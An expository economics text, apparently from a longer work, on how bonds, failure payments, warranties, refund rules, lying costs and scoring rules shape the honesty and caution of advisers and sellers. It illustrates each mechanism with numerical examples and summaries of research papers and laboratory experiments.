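The adviser must sell the forfeit before making a recommendation. If the sale came afterwards, a buyer who expected the average project to fail six times in ten would pay 0.36 for the forfeit. The adviser would then gain by recommending even a project that was certain to fail, since 0.3 + 0.36 is more than 0.6. The buyer must also have no way to make the project fail.

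Abramowicz and Ayres describe another arrangement, in which the dieter puts only $4,000 at risk and receives $6,000 for success. The difference between success and failure is still $10,000. This suits the dieter but would not suit this adviser, who can also recommend nothing. A reward for success makes recommending more attractive relative to silence, so the bond would have to be larger to keep the cutoff at 0.5.

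### Good advice that nobody hears

If the bond is too large, a fallible adviser withholds good but risky advice. With B = 1, the version B adviser withholds every project with confidence between 0.5 and 0.7. These make up a quarter of all projects, and acting on one would be worth 0.2 to the client on average, so she loses 0.05 averaged over all projects. If she judged the adviser by the share of recommendations that succeed, she would think the advice had improved, because that share rises from 65% to 75%.

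Advisers may be too cautious even without a bond. The client sees a recommendation that fails, but doesn't see what a withheld project would have earned, so a failure can damage the adviser's reputation when a missed opportunity can't. Suppose that each visible failure costs the version B adviser an amount R in future business. This loss adds to the bond, and the cutoff becomes 1 − 0.3/(B + R). The client wants the two penalties to add up to 0.6. If R is 0.2, a bond of 0.4 is enough, and if R is 0.6, she should ask for no bond at all. If R is 1, the adviser is already as cautious as with the bond of 1 above, and the adviser would have to receive 0.4 after each failure to restore the right cutoff. (The reputation of a biased adviser also depends on what clients infer about the bias, which is a later subject.)

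The loss may be larger for advisers whom clients respect. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models an organisation that always follows safe advice, and is more likely to follow risky advice when the expert has a good reputation. A respected expert's risky proposal will probably be carried out and could then fail in public, while an unknown expert's may never be tried. Successes don't bring a proportionally larger reward, so the respected expert needs stronger evidence before recommending a risk. Over two periods, though, an expert may do well to experiment early and become cautious once established.

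Caution can also make advice less specific. In *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022), only competent experts can identify the correct action, and an expert's reputation depends on whether the client's action turns out correct. If looking incompetent would hurt them enough, competent experts hide what they know and give a blanket recommendation instead of explaining when each action is right. A doctor might tell every patient to take a drug rather than say which patients need it. The expert in this model has no bias, so fear of being wrong can distort advice on its own.

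### Paying the adviser after a failure

*Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) works out the cheapest way to make an overcautious adviser bolder. The adviser earns no commission but has a small stake in each project, with the same ratio of gain to loss as the organisation's. Career worries aside, the adviser therefore wants the same projects as the organisation. Some advisers have better evidence than others, but nobody knows which ones, not even the advisers. Future employers revise their opinion of the adviser's ability after seeing whether the adviser recommended a project and, if so, whether it succeeded.

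In the model, concern for reputation makes the adviser cautious, even though a success improves a reputation just as a failure harms it. A numerical example helps explain why. Half of all advisers are able, and the organisation gains 10 from a success and loses 10 from a failure, so it wants every project that the adviser thinks is at least 50% likely to succeed. If advisers recommended exactly those projects, employers would put the chance that an adviser is able at 0.56 after a success and 0.40 after a failure. Recommended projects would succeed 62.5% of the time, so employers' estimates would average 0.50, the same as before. But an adviser who recommends a project with exactly a 50% chance of success can expect an average estimate of only 0.48, because employers treat the project as an average recommendation when it is the least promising one.

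An adviser who recommends nothing keeps a reputation of 0.50, because able and less able advisers are silent equally often in this model. An adviser whose confidence in a project is 0.5 therefore prefers silence. With no correction, advisers recommend only projects in which their confidence is at least 0.525.

The organisation could offer a bonus for success or a payment after failure. Either one only has to persuade the adviser at the cutoff the organisation is aiming for, because more confident advisers will recommend their projects anyway. Let D be the amount this adviser expects to lose by recommending, counting both reputation and the adviser's own stake. At a cutoff of k, the adviser expects success with probability k and failure with probability 1 − k. The required payments are therefore

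- after a success: D / k
- after a failure: D / (1 − k)

A payment after failure costs the organisation less than a success bonus because it goes more often to advisers close to the cutoff. Most recommended projects are better than the one at the cutoff, so they succeed more often, and a success bonus goes mainly to confident advisers who needed no encouragement.

In the illustration, the organisation aims for a cutoff of 0.508, where D is 0.0139. It could pay 0.0274 after each success or 0.0283 after each failure. The success bonus is slightly smaller, but it is paid more often because 63% of recommendations succeed. Averaged over all projects, including those that advisers don't recommend, the bonus costs 0.0084 and the failure payment costs 0.0051, which is 39% less. This result requires only that the average recommended project be more promising than the one at the cutoff, which is always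 true when confidence varies continuously. It doesn't depend on advisers being averse to risk. Lukyanov and colleagues do not claim to have invented the idea, and cite Meunier and Ponssard (2024), who found a similar advantage in subsidising green projects only when they fail.

In the illustration, paying advisers 0.028 when a project fails does not encourage them to recommend bad projects. An adviser whose project fails also loses 0.4 and some reputation, and so is still much worse off than if they had stayed silent. The theory requires the adviser's own stake to be large enough compared with the career stake. If it were too small, an equilibrium might exist in which advisers recommended the projects they had least confidence in. An organisation can also protect advisers without cash, by promising not to dismiss them because an approved project failed, or by judging them on whether a decision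 was reasonable when they made it.

The organisation should never correct the caution completely. The table gives the costs in the illustration, averaged over all projects.

| Lowest confidence recommended | Project value lost | Payments after failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 (no payment) | 0.0126 | 0 | 0.0126 |
| 0.508 (best for the organisation) | 0.0012 | 0.0051 | 0.0063 |
| 0.500 (full correction) | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |

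A project with a confidence of exactly 0.5 is worth nothing to the organisation on average, and one just above 0.5 is worth very little. By giving up these projects, the organisation loses almost nothing and saves money on the payment it makes after every failure. The client in version B has no such reason to stop short of the ideal cutoff, because forfeited bonds cost her nothing.

With ideal advice the organisation would make 1.25 per project, and uncorrected caution reduces that by only about 1%. Lukyanov and colleagues chose the numbers to check that the theory gives plausible magnitudes, and they do not estimate how much real organisations lose through caution.

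Many organisations would find it hard to justify paying someone after a visible failure. If a rule limits such payments, the cheapest scheme pays up to the limit after failure and makes up the rest with a success bonus. This costs more, so the organisation accepts at least as much caution from the adviser as it would without the limit. If the rule forbids failure payments, any correction of the caution may cost more than it is worth. Two organisations with identical advisers and projects could therefore get different advice only because one allows payments after failure.

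An internal review can replace some or all of the payment. A reviewer who vetoes some of the bad projects that advisers recommend spares the advisers a share of the losses. If outsiders learn of a veto, it harms the adviser's reputation as much as a failure would, since both happen only when the adviser recommended a bad project. If the organisation keeps vetoes confidential, outsiders cannot tell them from silence, so the adviser risks less by recommending. At the cutoff of 0.508, a confidential review removes the need for any payment once it catches about 5% of bad projects, and a public one does so at about 7%. A much stronger review would make the adviser too willing to recommend, and the organisation would have to pay for silence to keep the same cutoff.

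### When to penalise failure and when to soften it

A bond suits an adviser who would recommend projects that the client would rather avoid, and protection after failure suits one who would withhold projects that the client wants. Using the wrong remedy makes the advice worse. Suppose the version B adviser, who has a commission and no bond, also received 0.1 after each failure. Recommending a project that was certain to fail would then bring 0.4, while recommending one with a confidence of 0.8 would bring 0.32. The adviser would still recommend everything, and would earn most from the worst projects. Conversely, adding a bond of 0.1 to the illustration of Lukyanov and colleagues would raise the cutoff from 0.525 to about 0.577, and the loss from excessive caution would rise from about 1% of the value of ideal advice to about 9%.

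Their result doesn't extend to an adviser on commission, because they assume the adviser is unbiased. They also assume that the organisation has committed in advance to carry out any project the adviser recommends, as some investment committees and product-launch rules require. That commitment rules out babbling. The client in the running example decides after hearing the advice, so any payment to the adviser must also keep the recommendation credible.

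Two other assumptions matter to an organisation that wants to use the result. First, the failure payment is added to a fixed salary. If the organisation could cut the salary to offset the expected payments, a success bonus and a failure payment might cost it the same in total. Second, advisers don't know their own ability. Lukyanov and colleagues cite Chen (2015), who showed that advisers who do know it may take too many risks instead of too few, in which case paying them after failures would encourage the wrong behaviour.

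## Warranties and refunds paid to the client

A warranty of 0.6 costs the version B adviser as much after a failure as a bond of 0.6, so the adviser recommends the same projects, those with a confidence of at least 0.5. But the client now receives the money. Since 35% of recommended projects fail, she collects an average of 0.21 per recommendation, or 0.079 averaged over all projects. With the 0.1125 she makes from the projects themselves, her average gain is 0.191.

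The client should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.079 per project for the warranty, and more if she dislikes risk. If the adviser collects that sum before looking at each project, the adviser's average earnings return to 0.1125 without an outside buyer for the forfeits.

Sellers usually include the charge for a warranty in the price, though, so they collect it only when they make a sale, and it works like extra commission. If the adviser collects a fee of 0.21 for each recommendation on top of the commission of 0.3, the adviser recommends every project with a confidence above 0.15. Bringing the cutoff back to 0.5, with a fee that just covers the average payout, requires raising the warranty to 2 and the fee to 0.7. The client is then 0.3 better off whether the project succeeds or fails, so she has no reason to help it succeed.

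A warranty also makes the client more willing to follow weak advice. With a bond of 0.35, the version B adviser recommends every project with a confidence above 0.143. These projects lose the client 0.057 on average, so she ignores the advice. With a warranty of 0.35, the same recommendations are worth 0.128 each to her after payouts, so she follows them all, although the projects are no better. Because she collects when a project fails, she also has a reason to claim that it failed, much as an employer who keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to accuse honest workers.

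### Why good sellers offer full warranties

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gave the classic argument that sellers will offer full warranties even if no law requires them. For example, a machine might be worth 100 if it works and nothing if it fails. Half the sellers have good machines, which fail 10% of the time, and half have poor ones, which fail 50% of the time. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so without warranties they would pay at most 70 for either.

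A seller who promises to pay 100 if the machine fails can charge 100 for it, because the buyer gets that much whatever happens. The promise costs a seller of good machines 10 on average and leaves 90, which is more than the 70 he would get without a warranty. Once these sellers offer warranties, buyers know that a machine without one is poor and will pay at most 50 for it. A seller of poor machines also makes 50 by offering the full warranty. Buyers who dislike risk would pay less than 50 for an unprotected machine, so sellers of poor machines offer the warranty too.

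When there are many levels of quality, this happens in steps. The sellers with the most reliable products offer warranties first, which lowers what buyers will pay for the rest, and the next most reliable sellers then do the same. (Advisers who can prove their good news disclose it for the same reason.) In the end buyers can no longer tell from the warranty which product is better, but they don't need to know, because the seller bears the whole cost of failure. If a seller offers less than full cover, buyers infer that the product is among the worst.

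### When the buyer's own conduct matters

This argument assumes that the buyer cannot affect whether the product fails. Cooper and Ross (1985) dropped that assumption and treated a warranty as insurance under double moral hazard, where buyer and seller can each take less care at the other's expense. Andreoni (2018), in *Satisfaction Guaranteed*, describes their paper as the origin of the literature on warranties.

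Suppose a machine's failure costs the buyer 100, and the warranty pays her W if it fails. She can lower the chance of failure by 10 percentage points with maintenance that costs her 5, and the seller can lower it by another 10 points by spending 4 on better parts. Neither can see what the other does. Maintenance saves the buyer a tenth of 100 − W, so she does it only if W is at most 50. Better parts save the seller a tenth of W, so the seller buys them only if W is at least 40. A warranty of 45 gives both of them a reason to take care, while a full warranty gives the buyer none. If the better parts cost 6, the seller buys them only if W is at least 60, so no warranty gives both a reason to take care.

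Lutz (1989) showed in *Warranties as Signals Under Consumer Moral Hazard* that high quality may even come with a low warranty. Suppose a well-made machine fails 5% of the time with maintenance and 30% without it, while a crude one fails 40% of the time either way. Under a full warranty, buyers maintain neither machine. If both sell for 100, the maker of the good one keeps 70 on average after payouts, and the maker of the crude one keeps 60.

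The maker of the good machine can do better by offering only 75 on failure. The buyer then loses 25 if the machine fails, which is enough to make maintenance worthwhile. At a price of 89, this maker is left with 85.25 after payouts. A maker of crude machines who copied the offer would be left with 59, and so prefers the full warranty. A shopper who chose the larger warranty would therefore get the worse machine. Across a whole market, warranties and reliability could be positively related, negatively related or, if every seller offers full cover as in Grossman's argument, unrelated. A weak correlation would therefore not show that buyers learn nothing from warranties.

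### A refund that makes sales talk believable

Grossman's sellers know how good their product is when they choose the warranty. Inderst and Ottaviani (2013), in *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms and the Role of Consumer Protection*, study a seller who fixes the contract first and only later learns how well the service suits a particular client. The terms therefore reveal nothing about her case, but they determine what the seller gains by misleading her. Events happen in this order:

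1. The seller sets a price and a refund q for early cancellation.
2. The seller meets a client, sees evidence of how well the service would suit her, and advises her. The advice is cheap talk.
3. The client signs or walks away. If she signs, she pays the price, and the seller spends a set-up cost that cannot be recovered.
4. The client learns what the service is worth to her. She then keeps the contract or cancels it for the refund. If she cancels, the seller saves k, the cost of providing the rest of the service.

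Suppose the set-up cost is 1, k is 2, the price is 5 and the refund is 4.5. A contract that the client keeps earns the seller 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. One that she cancels earns 5 − 4.5 − 1 = −0.5. The seller's expected profit from a signature is therefore

2 − 2.5 × (chance of cancellation)

This is positive only if the chance of cancellation is below 80%, so the seller recommends the contract only in those cases.

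The 2.5 in this formula is q − k, the refund minus what the seller saves. Advice can inform the client only if q exceeds k. If q were equal to k, the seller would earn the same from every signature and would recommend the contract to everybody, like the adviser on commission. If q were below k, cancelled contracts would be the most profitable, and the seller would most want to sign up the clients whom the service suits least. At a price of 5, the refund must also be above 4, so that the seller loses money on a contract that is certain to end early.

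Suppose the service is worth 6 to a client it suits and nothing to anyone else. The seller can sort clients into three groups by how likely the service is to suit them.

| Group | Share of clients | Chance of cancellation | Seller's profit from a signature | Client's gain from signing | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Weak | 20% | 78% | 0.05 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
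| Poor | 60% | 95% | −0.375 | −0.425 | −0.80 |

The seller recommends the contract to the strong and weak groups. A client who hears the recommendation doesn't know which group she is in, but she gains 0.115 on average by signing, so she signs. With a refund of 2, she would learn nothing from the recommendation. The service suits 19.4% of all clients, so she would pay at most 2.78. The seller would spend 3 on every contract, so no sale could benefit both of them.

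The seller signs too many contracts because it profits from clients in the weak group. Each of these contracts loses 0.12 in total, but the seller gains 0.05 and the client bears a loss that she can't foresee. A higher refund would make the seller stricter, because it would raise the expected cost of refunding a weak client by more than it would raise the price that clients will pay. Clients who hear a recommendation expect to cancel 59% of the time, so an extra 0.1 of refund is worth 0.059 to them. The seller knows that clients in the weak group will cancel 78% of the time, so the same 0.1 costs it 0.078 per contract.

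Raising the refund also leads to too many cancellations. A client who values the rest of the service at 3 will cancel for a refund of 4.5, although providing the service would cost only 2. When q is just above k, only clients who value the service at just above k cancel wrongly, and each of these cancellations wastes very little. The waste grows as the refund rises, while the benefit of stricter advice shrinks as the worst contracts disappear. Inderst and Ottaviani prove that the seller's best refund is above k but too low to stop every wasteful signature. The seller chooses this refund voluntarily because clients understand the terms and pay no more than the contract is worth to them on average, so any waste reduces the seller's profit.

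This could explain why shops often pay more for returned goods than the goods are then worth to them, which is known as the excess refund puzzle. Inderst and Ottaviani apply the same reasoning to online shops that publish customer reviews. A shop that hides bad reviews sells more, but if its refunds are generous, it also loses more money on returns. They therefore predict that shops with generous return policies will have franker reviews.

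A full refund works well for Grossman's sellers, but it would destroy the market here. The client would risk nothing by signing, so she would sign whatever the seller advised. Even at a price of 6, the seller would make 3 on the 19.4% of contracts that clients kept and lose 1 on each of the others, an average loss of 0.22 per contract.

Competition can remove the seller's reason to mislead clients. If it drives the price down to 3 and the refund to 2, the seller makes no profit on any client. A client who hears the truth signs only if she is in the strong group, and she cancels only when the service is worth less to her than it costs to provide.

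### Clients who believe everything

Inderst and Ottaviani's results reverse if clients are credulous, meaning that they believe whatever the seller tells them. The seller tells every client that the service will suit her perfectly. The client will then pay 6, and she puts no value on the refund because she doesn't expect to cancel. The seller knows that most clients will cancel, and so offers a refund below k. With a refund of 0.5, the seller earns 3 when a client keeps the contract and 4.5 when she cancels.

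A legal minimum refund can protect these clients. The table shows what happens in the example at different minimums, with the price at 6.

| Refund | Seller's profit if the client keeps the contract | Seller's profit if she cancels | Who is told to sign | Average loss over all clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | Everyone | 4.43 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Everyone | 3.22 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 | Everyone | 1.21 |
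| 5.5 | 3 | −0.5 | Strong and weak groups | 0.12 |

At first, a higher minimum refund helps only by returning more money to clients who cancel. Once the seller loses money on cancellations, the advice also improves. Competition helps less here than it does with wary clients, because it lowers the price but the seller still recommends the contract to everyone and keeps the refund too low. Clients who buy a physical product may have some protection even without a law, because they can resell it instead of accepting a poor refund.

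For wary clients, a minimum refund above what the seller would choose anyway only adds wasteful cancellations. Inderst and Ottaviani therefore suggest a minimum equal to k, the amount the seller saves when a client cancels. Sellers with wary clients already offer more, so it would not affect them, but it would help credulous clients. In the example, credulous clients would still lose 3.22 on average.

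Existing rules on cancellation and refunds tend to cover the kinds of selling where buyers seem most likely to be credulous. When Inderst and Ottaviani wrote, American buyers had three days to cancel many purchases of $25 or more made away from the seller's premises, and a European directive gave buyers seven days after a doorstep sale. Many American states required a refund period, typically 30 days, for people replacing a life insurance policy or annuity. Inderst and Ottaviani knew of no systematic study of how such rules had worked in practice.

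### Bad recommendations that clients expect

A client who regrets following a recommendation was not necessarily gullible. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows that a firm may recommend a product to people it doesn't suit even when every customer knows it does this.

In their model, some customers are flexible and value the product the same whatever its features. Others are picky, and only the firm knows whether the product will suit them. Suppose flexible customers value the product at 90, and picky ones value it at 110 if it suits them and 30 if it doesn't, with equal chances. Each unit costs 75 to supply, and 30 of every 100 customers are picky. If the firm recommends honestly and charges 90, it sells to all 70 flexible customers and the 15 picky ones whom the product suits, for a profit of 1,275.

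The 15 picky customers whom the product suits would have paid 110, but the firm can't charge them more without losing the flexible customers. It can instead recommend the product to 5 of the 15 picky customers whom it doesn't suit. A picky customer who hears the recommendation now has a three-in-four chance of a good match, which makes the product worth 90 to her on average, so she still buys. Profit rises to 1,350. Each of the 5 pays 90 for a product that is worth 30 to her and costs 75 to supply, so the inflated recommendations waste 45 per sale, or 225 in total.

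A rule that requires honest recommendations would remove this waste, but Peitz and Sobolev find that it can backfire when an independent platform makes the recommendations and takes a share of the seller's profit. Suppose 40 of the 100 customers are picky, and the seller also has its own website, which gives no recommendations and is inconvenient to use, a loss of 10 per customer. Without the rule, inflated recommendations waste 300. With the rule, the platform makes more by taking all the profit from sales at 110 to the picky customers whom the product suits. The 60 flexible customers then buy from the seller's website, and the inconvenience wastes 600 in total. In this model, the rule never leaves customers as a group worse off, because without it the seller and the platform take all their gains.

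In Peitz and Sobolev's model, the firm commits in advance to how often it will inflate its recommendations, and customers cannot return the product. If they could, a picky customer whom the product didn't suit would return it for any refund above 30, which would undo the extra sales that inflation brings.

### Guarantees and insurance advice in the laboratory

Andreoni cites a survey in which 95% of retailers accepted returns of goods in like-new condition. To test whether refund offers improve trade, he ran an experiment with 160 students, 40 in each of four conditions. In each of ten rounds, buyers and sellers met a new partner and started with 100 cents each. The buyer sent the seller any part of the 100 cents, the experimenter tripled it, and the seller chose how much to return. A guarantee allowed a dissatisfied buyer to cancel the trade and put both sides back at 100 cents.

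One condition had no guarantees, and another had a guarantee on every sale. In the other two, sellers chose whether to offer a guarantee, which was binding in only one of them. The table gives averages in cents for the last five rounds.

| Condition | Buyer sent | Seller returned | Buyer earned | Seller earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 44 | 43 | 99 | 189 |
| Guarantee on every sale | 80 | 130 | 147 | 188 |
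| Optional and binding: offered | 88 | 121 | 135 | 194 |
| Optional and binding: not offered | 5 | 2 | 97 | 112 |
| Optional and not binding: offered | 57 | 72 | 115 | 196 |
| Optional and not binding: not offered | 18 | 2 | 83 | 154 |

Putting a binding guarantee on every sale raised the gains from trade by 53%, and buyers got all of the increase. When a seller returned 1.2 times what the buyer had sent, buyers claimed a refund more than half the time, and sellers did best by returning between 1.4 and 1.7 times as much. If everyone cared only about money, sellers would have returned no more, or barely more, than the buyer had sent and kept nearly all the gain.

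When the guarantee was optional and binding, offering it predicted a seller's behaviour well, although sellers who didn't offer it also had very little to return. By the last round, 18 of the 20 sellers offered it. Sellers also offered guarantees when they were free to ignore them, and then honoured only 7 of 40 refund requests. Even so, the sellers who offered these non-binding guarantees returned more than buyers had sent. Andreoni calculates that a buyer who sent all 100 cents whenever a seller offered one would have ended up with 128 cents on average, so buyers were too suspicious, like Chung and Harbaugh's clients. Two sellers never offered the guarantee and kept almost everything they received. Andreoni suggests that they may have been willing to take the money but not to lie about it.

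The sellers in this experiment decided how well to treat the buyer after receiving the money, so it is better evidence on whether a guarantee makes sellers deliver than on whether it makes them give honest advice. It also shows that a guarantee's effect depends heavily on enforcement. In the United States, the Magnuson–Moss Warranty Act of 1975 lets buyers sue sellers who don't honour a money-back guarantee. In one case, the Federal Trade Commission ordered QT Inc., which sold bracelets, to hand over $22.5 million in profits and pay up to $87 million in refunds. But Andreoni doubts that many people would file a complaint over a small purchase.

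When a third party insures the buyer, a seller who lets her down doesn't pay for her loss. In *To insure or not to insure?*, Grodeck, Tausch and colleagues (2023) tested whether the seller's advice about this kind of insurance could still build trust. In their experiment, 332 people traded over ten rounds. The buyer could pay 25 points for a product worth 40 to her, and the seller could then spend 10 to ship it or keep the money and send nothing. The buyer could insure her payment for 8 points. In two of the three treatments, the seller first had to advise her for or against buying the insurance.

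A seller who cared only about money would lose nothing by advising a buyer to go without protection and then not shipping. Grodeck and colleagues expected many sellers to find this harder than failing to ship without having given that advice, because they would feel responsible for the buyer's loss or feel that they had lied.

| | No advice | Advice, seller sees whether the buyer insured | Advice, seller doesn't see |
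|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who advised against insurance | – | 81% | 71% |
| Buyers who bought the product | 51% | 67% | 68% |
| Buyers who bought it without insurance | 20% | 48% | 36% |
| Orders that sellers shipped | 44% | 61% | 54% |
| Buyer's average points per round | 33.1 | 36.1 | 34.9 |

Without advice, buyers would have done better to keep the 35 points they began each round with than to buy, and an uninsured purchase lost them between 5 and 6 points on average. When sellers had advised against insurance and could see that the buyer had followed the advice, they shipped 68% of orders, and an uninsured purchase gained the buyer about 2 points on average. When sellers couldn't see whether the buyer had insured, the increase in shipping was too small to rule out chance, and buyers did about as well as if they had never bought anything.

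## Penalties for exaggeration and for wrong probabilities

The penalty under a bond or warranty depends on whether the advice failed, which suits a recommendation to act. Other advice can be slightly or badly wrong. An adviser may put the right budget at 0.45 when it is 0.40, or say that a project has a 70% chance of success when the true figure is 55%. The penalty for such advice can grow with the size of the error.

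### When bigger lies cost more

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008; journal version 2009) adds a penalty for exaggeration to the Crawford–Sobel model. The adviser claims that a particular state is the true one, and each step further from the truth adds more to the penalty than the last. The penalty could come from random audits, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying.

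Let the bias be 0.05, as before, and let the penalty be w times the squared distance between the claim and the true state. Suppose that w is 1 and the client subtracts 0.05 from the claims she hears. An adviser who sees 0.40 wants a decision of 0.45 and has these choices, among others:

| Claim | Client's decision | Loss from the decision | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
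| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The adviser claims 0.45 instead of an honest 0.40, so the client is right to subtract 0.05. With cheap talk, each correction led to more exaggeration, but here the penalty for a larger lie would exceed the gain. The adviser would like to avoid the penalty by telling the truth, but the client expects exaggeration and would take 0.40 to mean 0.35.

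In general, raising the claim by a small amount d gains the adviser about 2xd and adds 2wd times the current exaggeration to the penalty. The two balance when the exaggeration is x/w. It is smaller in the lowest states, because an adviser in state 0 has nobody below to be told apart from and can simply tell the truth. In Kartik's exact solution,

claim − state = (x/w)(1 − e^(−w × claim/x))

With w = 1, the exaggeration has reached 0.049 by state 0.15.

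The pattern fails for the highest states because claims can't exceed 1. An adviser in state 0.97 would have to claim 1.02, so advisers in the highest states all claim 1 and the client can't tell those states apart. Some advisers in slightly lower states also prefer to claim 1, so the group starts at state 0.931. In that state, the adviser loses 0.005 either by claiming 0.981, which reveals the state, or by claiming 1, which leads to a decision of 0.966.

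| Weight w | Usual exaggeration | States that all claim 1 | Client's average loss | Adviser's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (three-interval cheap talk) | – | – | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | Above 0.801 | 0.0007 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.05 | Above 0.931 | 0.00003 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | Above 0.981 | Under 0.000001 | 0.003 |

The adviser also gains from a heavier penalty. The usual penalty for exaggerating is w(x/w)², or x²/w, which falls as w rises because the adviser exaggerates less. Burning money to reveal every state left the adviser with an average loss of 0.0525, more than ten times the loss here at w = 1.

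Kartik proves that if the states have an upper limit and the truth always carries the smallest penalty, no penalty of this kind, however heavy, lets the client distinguish every state. In the equilibria Kartik describes, the client can identify each low state, but high states are grouped together. As the penalty grows, claims approach the truth and the group at the top shrinks toward nothing. As the penalty vanishes, almost every adviser makes the highest claims, and the client learns about as much as from cheap talk. Other equilibria may exist, but they fail a formal test of what clients could reasonably infer from unexpected claims.

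A penalty also makes some advice useful when the client would learn nothing from cheap talk. At a bias of 0.3, any w above 0.05 lets her learn something. With w = 1, she learns the state exactly if it is below about 0.6.

A penalty for exaggeration can also change whether she should ask for advice or let the adviser decide. If an adviser with a bias of 0.05 made the decision, she would lose 0.0025, much less than the 0.016 she loses with cheap talk. With w = 0.25, she loses only 0.0007 by listening. For weights of 0.25 or more, Kartik proves that listening is better than delegating at biases below 3/16, and finds the same numerically at larger biases.

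### Probabilities that come true too rarely

A client usually cannot tell from one outcome whether a forecast of 70% was exaggerated. She needs to count how often many such forecasts came true. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, did this for Redfin, a property website that labelled a house a "hot home" if its algorithm gave it at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

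A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. In Guo and Shmaya's model, the adviser incurs a penalty proportional to their miscalibration, the average gap between the forecast and the true frequency. The client sees the forecast but not how the adviser chose it.

Even a heavy penalty for wrong probabilities doesn't make the adviser reveal everything. In version A of the running example, four projects in ten are good. The adviser can say "50%" about all the good projects and two-thirds of the bad ones, and "0%" about the rest. Half of the projects in the first group are good, so both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If the client acts on "50%", the adviser earns the commission on eight projects in ten. On average, the adviser then earns 0.24 and the client gains nothing. With a large enough bond, the adviser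 earned 0.12 and the client gained 0.4.

The adviser is tempted to say "50%" about still more bad projects. Each additional one earns the adviser 0.3 and adds 0.5 to total miscalibration, so a penalty of 0.6 per unit is enough to deter this. With a penalty of 0.3, the client can act on "50%" only half the time, because acting on it more often would lead the adviser to say it about more bad projects. The adviser then earns 0.12, and the client still gains nothing.

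Guo and Shmaya prove that a heavy enough penalty can bring the adviser's payoff as close as we like to the payoff from publicly committing to a forecasting rule in advance. This happens in some equilibrium if the penalty is a convex function of the true frequencies and every decision open to the client is the single best one for some belief. Less helpful equilibria remain, such as one in which the adviser always says "40%" and the client ignores it. But if the penalty also rises at least in proportion to the error, a sufficiently heavy one rules these out for people who reason carefully about each other. A client who unexpectedly heard "100%" would have to believe it, because the penalty for a false claim would outweigh anything the adviser could gain from it.

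The result differs from Kartik's because honesty is defined differently. Kartik's adviser can avoid the penalty only by naming the exact state, whereas a calibrated adviser can group good and bad cases under one accurate percentage. An adviser who is unsure can do the same. In version B, projects with a confidence between 0.2 and 0.8 succeed half the time on average, so an adviser can truthfully say "50%" about all of them. They make up 75% of projects, twice the share the client would want.

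The shape of the penalty affects the forecasts too. If the penalty for small errors is close to zero, the adviser always exaggerates a little. By the formula in one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, an adviser facing a certain level of penalty forecasts a 70% chance that a product will suit the client, when such products do so half the time. The client understands that the figure is inflated and buys anyway, so exaggeration needn't deceive anyone.

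A light penalty can lead an adviser to make more extreme claims. In an example with three kinds of product, moving 1% of products from the worse label to the better one adds 0.5 percentage points of miscalibration if the adviser's two claims are close together and 0.8 if they are far apart. The distant claims are therefore easier to believe when the penalty is light. Guo and Shmaya suggest that this helps explain the strict standard for Airbnb's "superhosts", who may cancel no more than one booking in a hundred.

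Clients and regulators see a finite record, so an honest forecaster can look miscalibrated by chance. If someone correctly says "70%" about each of a hundred independent events, the share that happen will differ from 70% by more than five percentage points in over a fifth of such records. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies a repeated test in which an adviser who fails incurs a penalty and the client ignores the adviser's forecasts until the adviser passes again. If the penalty is too low, the adviser may gain by failing the test occasionally.

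### Scoring each forecast

A scoring rule penalises each forecast separately once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if an adviser who cares only about the average score can never do better than to report their true confidence, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The quadratic rule is a common example. With a weight of 30, an adviser who reports r pays 30(1 − r)² if the project succeeds and 30r² if it fails. An adviser whose true confidence is p expects to pay

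30(r − p)² + 30p(1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only if r = p. Unlike a calibration test, the rule also discourages giving good and bad projects the same probability. The version A adviser pays 7.5 each time for saying "50%", but nothing for saying "100%" about good projects and "0%" about bad ones.

Every strictly proper scoring rule rewards honest reporting, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that the rules differ in how strongly they reward effort to gather better evidence. The rules also assume that the adviser is indifferent to risk, which *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) notes is hard to ensure in practice.

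A strictly proper rule can still fail to elicit honest reports if the adviser has a stake in the decision. Suppose the client in version B takes reports at face value and acts at 0.5 or above, and that everyone will learn whether the project would have succeeded, even if the client stays out. An adviser with a confidence of 0.45 can earn the commission of 0.3 by reporting 0.5, which adds only 30 × 0.05² = 0.075 to the expected penalty. The added penalty equals the commission only when the exaggeration reaches 0.1, so advisers with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.5 all report 0.5.

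These projects are one in eight, and acting on them loses the client 0.1 on average, so her gain falls from 0.1125 to 0.1. A heavier penalty would help only gradually, because its weight must rise fourfold to halve the range of false reports. If she knows the commission, she can instead act only on reports of at least 0.6. Advisers with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 would then report 0.6, and she would act on exactly the right projects.

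### Taking away the adviser's stake

The client could also charge the adviser 0.3 whenever she acts. The adviser then gains nothing from her decision, and the quadratic rule works again. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proves more generally that a payment rule makes honesty a best choice exactly when it consists of a proper score minus whatever the adviser gains from the client's decision. The theorem assumes that the client knows the adviser's stake in every decision and outcome, that she makes the best decision for herself given the report, and that she sees the outcome whatever she decides. The adviser doesn't need to know how the client will decide, as long as she promises to deduct the adviser's gain afterwards.

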